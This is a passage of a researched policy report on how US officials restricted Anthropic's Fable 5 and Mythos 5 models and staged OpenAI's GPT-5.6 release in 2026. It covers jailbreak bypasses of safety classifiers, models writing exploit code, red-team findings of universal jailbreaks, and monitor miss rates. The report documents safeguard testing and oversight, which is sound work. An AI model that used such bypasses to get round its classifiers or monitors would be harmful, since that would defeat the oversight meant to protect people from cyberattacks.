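The letter made no exception for allies. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and several French politicians argued that Europe should not depend on technology that another country could switch off. Export lawyers doubted whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon took the question to court.

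### What the bypass showed

Amazon's report is not public. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company disclosed the exploit code in a fuller account on June 30.

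Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. It is not clear how many of them had read the report.

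Officials weren't persuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. CAISI's published scores give this claim some support, because the earlier Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at building exploits.

The comparison with weaker models shows what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5, but not how much more a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Fable 5's underlying model was far more capable than Haiku 4.5. In 2025, government testers had turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into a universal one, so officials had some reason to worry about a minor weakness. But there is no public evidence that this bypass led to anything more serious, and Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak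 that gave access to abilities unique to Mythos.

Some critics suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that it was impossible to tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Two weeks later, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that retaliation was not the only motive. Bad relations may still have mattered, since officials might have given a company they trusted a few more days to respond.

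Anthropic's own publicity also made the government's fears easier to believe. Security researcher Peter Girnus said the company had described its product "as a munition in every press release" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### The safety margin

Anthropic called the bypass minor because it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, which it keeps because the classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests.

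Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and dangerous requests normally score above 70. If the classifier blocked only scores above 70, an attacker could get a request through by disguising it so that its score fell from 75 to 65. Blocking everything above 40 would stop the disguised request, but it would also block all the harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

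Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra refusals to annoy people, and many users did complain.

The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it lets through only requests from within the margin. In the invented example, this could be a request whose score falls from 45 to 35. The classifier has failed, but the request was probably harmless. A more serious jailbreak, whether narrow or universal, lets through requests that would normally score above 70.

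Anthropic classified the Amazon bypass and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. On this view the safeguards worked, because an attacker who got through the outer layer reached only routine defensive work. The argument is weak because Anthropic itself decides where that layer ends. Finding a vulnerability helps both attackers and defenders, and Anthropic's own diagram places it among ambiguous requests, between harmless and clearly dangerous ones. Officials could reasonably draw the line closer to the harmless end. Anthropic has since begun working with other firms on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

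Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the bypass technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

According to Anthropic, whose account of CAISI's assessment is the only public one, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards too, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to act.

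The new classifier wrongly flags more of programmers' routine coding and debugging requests, which Fable 5 then passes to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms. They could easily outnumber the attacks, because far more people debug software than try to break into it. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier over the following weeks.

The new classifier may do little to hinder an attacker who only wants the results Amazon's researchers got, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The classifier is more useful if the technique could have been developed into something worse.

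### From the shutdown to general access

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined them. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal.

On June 18 two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. The same day, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal.

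Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the later talks. According to unnamed people cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction. Lutnick ended the dispute with two letters, both addressed to Brown.

The first of these, on June 26, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Without that exemption, an American power company would have had to restrict access within its security team by nationality. Lutnick did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

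The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials mainly feared unknown users, because they could check a short list of partners but not the general public. It also gave officials more say over who was on the list. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, but Anthropic described the group approved on June 26 as small.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, first on its own services and later through the cloud companies. But it restored Mythos 5 to only some of its previous partners, and said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the others, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any of them, so this coordination was an informal condition that remained after the legal order ended.

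### The NSA loses Mythos 5

The shutdown also affected the NSA, which had reportedly wanted export controls. Two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One said some analysts had received notice that they would lose access. The other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

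A US official cited by *The Economist*'s defence editor said that the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority came through Project Glasswing. The teams had been using it to look for weaknesses in government networks. The order was meant to keep the models from Russian and Chinese military intelligence, but it also interrupted some American work against the same threat.

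The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off the NSA. The NSA employs US citizens, so it was one of the few customers whose users' nationality Anthropic hardly needed to check. It is unclear why Anthropic couldn't keep the NSA connected, or whether the NSA was among the partners that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. Anthropic and the press described those partners only as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

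### The terms of the withdrawal

Lutnick wrote that Commerce was lifting the controls after Anthropic agreed to three things, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, which cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. The same day, Anthropic published a longer list of commitments that overlaps with the three in the letter.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter, as reported | Anthropic's published commitments | Main difference |
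|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing risks | Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly; let the government test the new safeguards | The letter covers security risks in general; Anthropic's promise covers "significant" cases |
| Future models | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Anthropic limits early access to its most advanced models; the letter has no such limit |
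| Reporting | Report malicious activity to the government | Report significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns; share threat reports before publishing them | Anthropic adds jailbreaks, which researchers may find without any malice |
| Joint research | No such condition | Provide dedicated teams, computing power and red-teaming expertise | Only Anthropic mentions it |
| Industry standard | Work on protocols with the government | Work towards a shared, voluntary standard with the government and other companies | Anthropic wants the same standard for its competitors |
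| Return of the controls | Possible if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments | No mention | Only Lutnick mentions it |

The last row matters most. Commerce kept the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Spencer Fane. Anthropic could therefore face a new licence requirement even if it kept all its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reconsidering and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

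The commitments on early access are also less voluntary than they appear in Anthropic's post. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years without a legal duty. It still had no such duty after June 30, but it had promised to cooperate on future models, and the official who received that promise could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to agree to requests beyond its published list.

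Nobody outside the talks can check what the two sides agreed. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators complained that the two sides had negotiated "outside of public view". The technical reason for lifting the controls is also unclear. Miller reported that Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but the main known change was a classifier against one technique. Lutnick also wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, although the June order had stated that it did not create an approval requirement.

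Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its June objection, it argued that this should happen under a law, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Kessler's defence before Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. The hearing was about the bureau's budget, and his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), doesn't mention Anthropic. But members of both parties brought up how the bureau makes policy, and Kessler answered questions about the case.

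Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that the government makes independent assessments. Asked whether the bureau had done the analysis, Kessler said that CAISI, elsewhere in the Commerce Department, handles that function.

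This account is hard to reconcile with the dates. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick sent the letter on Friday, which left about a day for any new evaluation. CAISI had apparently tested the model earlier, but if those tests had shown an unacceptable risk, officials would have had good reason to object before the launch, and Anthropic says they didn't. Amazon's report is the most likely explanation for the change, even if officials then made their own judgement of it. Transformer's report that CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision also seems inconsistent with Kessler's answer.

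Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that they didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off. Commerce could therefore stop worldwide access to a model on its own authority, while an ordinary licence for a single foreign customer would have gone to all three departments. This arrangement is faster, but nobody outside Commerce has to check the evidence first. In this case, a department with its own cyber experts might have asked why weaker models could do the same thing.

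Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in Trump's June order. This is the clearest public statement by a named official that the government could use export controls against companies that don't follow the voluntary framework. An unnamed official had similarly told Axios a month earlier that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

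The threat doesn't fit the Anthropic case well. The path Kessler described did not yet exist on June 12, because the agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework. Anthropic had also told the government about the launch and let it test the safeguards. Another company could reasonably conclude that early cooperation doesn't protect a release if officials change their minds afterwards.

Kessler presented the controls as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When asked whether public rules for the industry would follow, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access, listed in its *News and Updates*. The announcement covers advanced chips and servers but does not mention access to AI models.

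## GPT-5.6: a release limited at the government's request

On June 26, 2026, the day Lutnick let some partners use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies. The White House had asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. No legal order behind the request is publicly known. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited release.

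### The request

*Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, first reported the request on June 25 in The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) but did not say which officials had made it. An unnamed source told Axios that it came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

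Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. This cooperation reportedly began before Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, so the shutdown doesn't explain why OpenAI first went to officials, though it did show the company what could happen if it ignored them.

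Unnamed sources said the government stepped in because of what the model could do. One told Axios that it had "Mythos-like" capability. Another told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both saw it as "on par" with Mythos, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). OpenAI's own test results support this for Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol scores 73.5% on ExploitBench, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 47.9% for GPT-5.5. (CAISI's scores on this benchmark were lower for the same models, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

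The argument doesn't hold for Luna, the cheapest of the three models. Luna scored 33.2%, well below GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI may have preferred to launch the three together, but if officials asked it to hold back Luna as well, Luna's skill at building exploits can't have been the reason.

OpenAI might have started with a small group anyway. According to Axios, it had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that it would start with only around 20 customers or that the government would approve each one. OpenAI's announcement also cited its uncertainty about the model as a reason for "a phased release". Officials probably influenced the size and membership of the first group more than the decision to have one. OpenAI's original launch date isn't public, so the delay the government caused could be shorter or longer than 13 days.

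### Lutnick's call to Altman

Altman and Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke about the release on Wednesday, June 24, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story. What they said is known only from unnamed sources. One, cited by Axios, said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

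The Information's sources described the call as a warning. As The Decoder relayed it, OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick warned it not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the warning was about a public release.

In all three versions, Lutnick expected agencies to approve the model first, but it is unclear whether he meant before the preview or only before the public launch. If he meant the preview, OpenAI had to satisfy more than the two offices that had made the request. Neither Axios nor Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick threatened export controls, but he had little need to, because he had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier.

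### Customer-by-customer approval

Altman told OpenAI's staff in a June 25 memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement was milder, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) includes a slightly fuller description from the company, which said that it gave officials names and they gave feedback.

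Partners could then use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI planned to add more companies the following week. On July 7 it announced the public launch and began to expand the preview worldwide.

OpenAI didn't name the first customers or, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, publish the terms of the arrangement. It isn't publicly known who checked the names, what they looked for or whether they turned anyone down. "Feedback" could mean anything from a comment to a veto. Altman's memo suggests a veto, and OpenAI would have taken a large risk by giving access to a company that officials opposed.

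The administration had similarly approved Anthropic's list of 111 additional organisations for Mythos. Officials can check 20 or even 111 organisations one at a time, but not the millions of people who use ChatGPT, so customer-by-customer approval can only delay general access or replace it.

OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Some outside developers seem to have lost access to a model they were already using. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes a post by Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, about the time "when we lost access to 5.6".

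### The critical cyber threshold

OpenAI grades its models' cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. One way to reach "Critical", the top level, is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High.

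To test whether Sol reached the Critical level, OpenAI gave it the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including web browsers, and let it pursue many lines of attack at once for days. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the public launch, Sol found credible memory flaws and built parts of exploits but never a complete, working one. Although it searched well, it was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort.

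This is reasonable evidence that Sol couldn't attack such targets alone. It is weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with Sol, because a human expert could supply the missing judgement. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds can't capture every way of combining a model with other tools. The government's threshold for covered frontier models is also secret, so GPT-5.6 could exceed it while staying below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

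Outside tests gave mixed evidence of how much Sol had improved on GPT-5.5. Irregular, a security company, set challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of 197, while GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205. Irregular judged Sol's overall attacking ability equal to or slightly above GPT-5.5's. UK AISI saw a bigger improvement on the simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. Sol completed the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. UK AISI's result better supports the government's concern, although the network had no active defenders.

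### How well the safeguards held

OpenAI's automated red-teaming, in which its own models searched for universal jailbreaks, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. A thousand A100s would need about a month to do the same work.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on a set of hacking tasks. The jailbreak had little effect on the model's capability. With the safeguards set to record problems without blocking them, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

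OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already reported these results on June 26, so this work did not come from the extra two weeks. The 700,000 hours measure effort and don't show that the model is secure. Human testers at UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits.

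As in 2025, OpenAI gave the testers help that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI said it had worked to block each jailbreak they reported, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones. Four private red teams also tested the safeguards for over a month, starting on June 3, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the public launch.

By these accounts, Fable 5 had done better in testing, since nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it before its release. Yet the government forced it offline over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The comparison is rough because the testers may have had different access and different amounts of time, but resistance to jailbreaks alone can't explain why the government treated the two releases so differently. OpenAI had agreed to a small preview, whereas Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to everyone and declined to withdraw it.

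### Which changes can be identified

On the day of the public launch, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Fortune (2026) reported that he had dealt with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, among others. Axios' account of the interview doesn't list the changes, but OpenAI's documents from June 26 and July 9 differ in several ways.

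| Subject | June 26 | July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of Sol's cyber safeguards | Described as OpenAI's most robust yet | Block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards |
| Blocked requests | May fail or take longer | Users can easily retry them on a less capable model |
| Individual security professionals with special access | Must verify their identity | Must also use a physical security key or similar device from September 1 |
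| High-risk organisations and countries | Not mentioned | OpenAI is taking "additional steps" to restrict access |
| UK AISI's tests of the safeguards | Not reported | Universal jailbreaks in every round; OpenAI worked to block those reported |
| Share of dangerous cyber examples that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these changes to the US government. The restriction on high-risk countries looks most like a government request, because Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the danger of foreign military intelligence getting the company's models. Sol's tenfold increase in blocking is relative to earlier models rather than the preview version, so OpenAI may have had some of the stricter blocking in place by June 26.

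In both reports, the monitoring system missed about a fifth of the dangerous examples, so the preview doesn't seem to have improved the miss rate. OpenAI chose difficult examples on purpose, so the system probably does better in ordinary use.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed the models themselves. The company didn't answer when asked, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). The two reports give identical scores for how well the models refuse dangerous biology questions. The scores may match because OpenAI changed only the surrounding safeguards, or because it reprinted the earlier results.

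The US government's own testing is hard to trace. A source told Axios that CAISI ran additional tests before the launch and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. But Transformer found no vulnerabilities attributed to CAISI in OpenAI's safety documents. CAISI may have tested the model while more senior officials decided what to do. Altman, who had good reason to speak well of the government, called its technical abilities "impressive".

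The stricter safeguards lead to more refusals for users, as Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 did. OpenAI warned that blocking too much creates a security risk, because defenders lose help with testing and patching while attackers turn to other models.

### Did the government approve the release?

On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI also said it had approval, according to Fortune. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

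OpenAI and the White House may have been describing the same conversation. In late June, OpenAI said officials supported its plan for a broad launch unless further testing raised concerns. If testing raised none, officials could have told OpenAI that they had no objection. OpenAI could then call that a green light, and the White House could truthfully say it had issued no permit. But the White House's denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported insistence that agencies approve GPT-5.6. A week before the denial, Lutnick had also written that Commerce worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

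The wording affects who is held responsible if something goes wrong. If a criminal used GPT-5.6 to shut down a hospital and officials had approved the release, Congress could ask what they tested and why they were satisfied. Without that approval, OpenAI alone would have to answer for the launch, even though officials influenced its timing. Responsibility would also be unclear if a company suffered an attack because it was left out of the preview, because OpenAI could blame the government's list and the White House could say that OpenAI chose its own customers.

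Each side benefits from its own account of the delay. The Next Web pointed out that government involvement gives OpenAI some political cover, and the White House's account lets officials influence a release without taking responsibility for it. Whether officials forced the delay could also come up in court if someone argues that they did so unlawfully.

Informal approval gives a developer little protection. Fable 5 had government approval too, according to a person close to Anthropic cited by Dawn, but that didn't prevent the export controls. No publicly known rule or agreement stops officials from changing their minds about GPT-5.6 in the same way.

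### Reactions

David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier, was unhappy about the request to OpenAI. He wrote on X that Trump had been right to see AI as a global race that America would win by being pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

Sacks is right that American developers face delays that their Chinese competitors don't. Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, but the July tests by CAISI and UK AISI suggest that Kimi K3, at least, is still behind. It completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with seven for Sol. A 13-day delay would reduce a lead of that size only slightly.

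Repeated or unpredictable delays could do much more harm. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that AI advances quickly because developers keep overtaking one another. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, who may value AI companies less if the government controls their launch dates. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build with "a moving target".

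The administration's defenders answered that models this powerful need adequate safeguards first. Some in the industry partly agreed. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called government involvement "super important" but wanted a better balance between safety and access.

Altman's comments changed over the two weeks. In the June 25 memo he wrote that customer-by-customer approval was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work towards something more sustainable. After the launch he told CNBC, "I thought it was a very productive process," according to Axios, though he added that some things could be improved next time. He could, without contradiction, dislike the process as a permanent rule and be pleased with how it turned out. He also had other models to release and needed the same officials' goodwill, so his praise is weaker evidence than his earlier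 complaint.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" among developers and in the country as a whole about how the White House vets AI models. CNN had also found that AI companies couldn't tell which agency was in charge, because the White House made the request to OpenAI but the Commerce Department had imposed the controls on Anthropic. A White House official said only that the administration was working with developers on "shared approaches". The framework completed in August may have cleared up the confusion for the companies that have seen it.

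### Later models

Axios expected other developers to face the same process, but there is little evidence so far that they have. In the week of GPT-5.6's public launch, Meta released an updated model and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI made its leading model, Grok 4.5, available to the public. Neither Axios nor Cyprus Mail mentions a government request to delay either model, though there could have been a private one. Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month but didn't report a delay.

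OpenAI held back its next major model, Astra, in August. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in safety tests. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that stayed below Critical, to vetted security professionals. The article attributes Astra's delay to the test result and doesn't mention a request from officials. OpenAI has since released Astra, but it is unclear how much of the delay, if any, was due to government review.

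## The NSA's requests in autumn 2026: encryption research, unreleased models and British testers

In the autumn of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause research that might weaken encryption. ONCD, the White House cyber office, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Outsiders could see the delay begin and end when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June, but these requests were much harder to see. VandeHei also reported that the administration had turned back several models. No legal order behind any of these actions is publicly known.

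### Why encryption is harder to repair than software

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but factoring 3,233 to recover those two numbers is harder. RSA-2048, a widely used standard, relies on the same difficulty with a number 617 digits long. Anyone who found a fast enough way to factor such numbers could read messages protected by the standard, even if the software that sent them had no bugs.

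Maintainers can often patch a software flaw within days, but if an encryption algorithm turns out to be weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to another. Governments and companies are already moving to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. The move takes years, and it won't protect messages that spies have already copied. Lotz (2026) noted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* that the NSA had recently warned of adversaries who are preparing to decrypt protected information once the technology allows it.

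### From published attacks to a private pause

In July, Anthropic was still publishing this kind of research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital messages. The other targeted AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which scrambles data in repeated rounds, but it worked only on versions with fewer rounds than the real cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

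The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted the next day by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of breaking codes, because standards bodies were still choosing between new algorithms and it was better to find the weak ones before everybody adopted them. He made an exception for AI undermining all of the hard mathematical problems behind encryption at once.

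Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The New York Times reported the request on December 3, weeks after it was made, citing people familiar with the matter. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the report. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team at each company that would coordinate closely with the NSA, so it apparently did not want the research to end altogether.

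VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal unfinished research and use it in its own attempts to break encryption. Even without a complete attack, a promising approach could save a thief months of work.

### Which companies stopped

The fullest account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reported that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request:

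- Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of the two people.
- Google's work came to an effective standstill in November.
- OpenAI had also paused, but the story gave no date.

VandeHei, however, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The accounts may differ because a company can stop looking for new attacks and still test what its models can do. It is also unclear how the pause applied to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods. Anthropic may have finished that work before October, or the NSA may not have objected to it.

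None of the companies has publicly confirmed the pause. Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred the news agency to the joint statement of December 5. But *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces related reports by The Information, the New York Times, Axios and Reuters, all within about a week. Some of the reports may share sources, but together they make it likely that the NSA asked for a pause and that at least some work stopped.

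### What the companies disclosed on December 5

The public learned of the discoveries from the government first. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the findings "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the NSA meant the danger was serious but some way off, though neither notice made that clear.

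Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies gave out some facts and withheld others:

| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
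| They are not an immediate threat to the public | How much computing power or time an attack would need |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected | How the models found the weaknesses |
| The companies found them "in recent months" | The exact dates |
| Both companies will limit their models' help with new attacks on widely used cryptography | Whether the NSA had asked them to pause research |

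Keeping the algorithms secret avoids telling attackers where to look, but it also means that a bank using several kinds of encryption can't tell which to replace first. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Faisal reported that RSA-2048 had not been broken. The companies advised replacing all of the older methods sooner, and moved their own deadline for doing so from several years away to the first half of 2027.

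In this episode, only the limits on what models will help with directly affect released products. OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening the safeguards on commercial models as well as internal ones, so a customer with legitimate reasons to test an encryption method may get less help than before.

The statement also hints that the companies disagreed with the government about the pause. They wrote that they had emphasised "the need to move responsibly and quickly", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet the White House shared the statement on X, along with one from Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who praised the cooperation between the companies and the government.

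OpenAI's Sam Altman was more supportive of the government. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". This is the closest a named company leader has come to confirming that officials control the research, but he did not describe a request to stop it.

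### The rules the NSA is considering

The pause may be a first step towards more permanent restrictions. Reuters' two sources said the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. Under these rules, people in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking discovery.

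The clearance rule could exclude many of the people who do the work. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for American staff. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work, because the government would have classified it. Governments often require clearances for contractors on secret projects but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. According to Reuters, this would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s.

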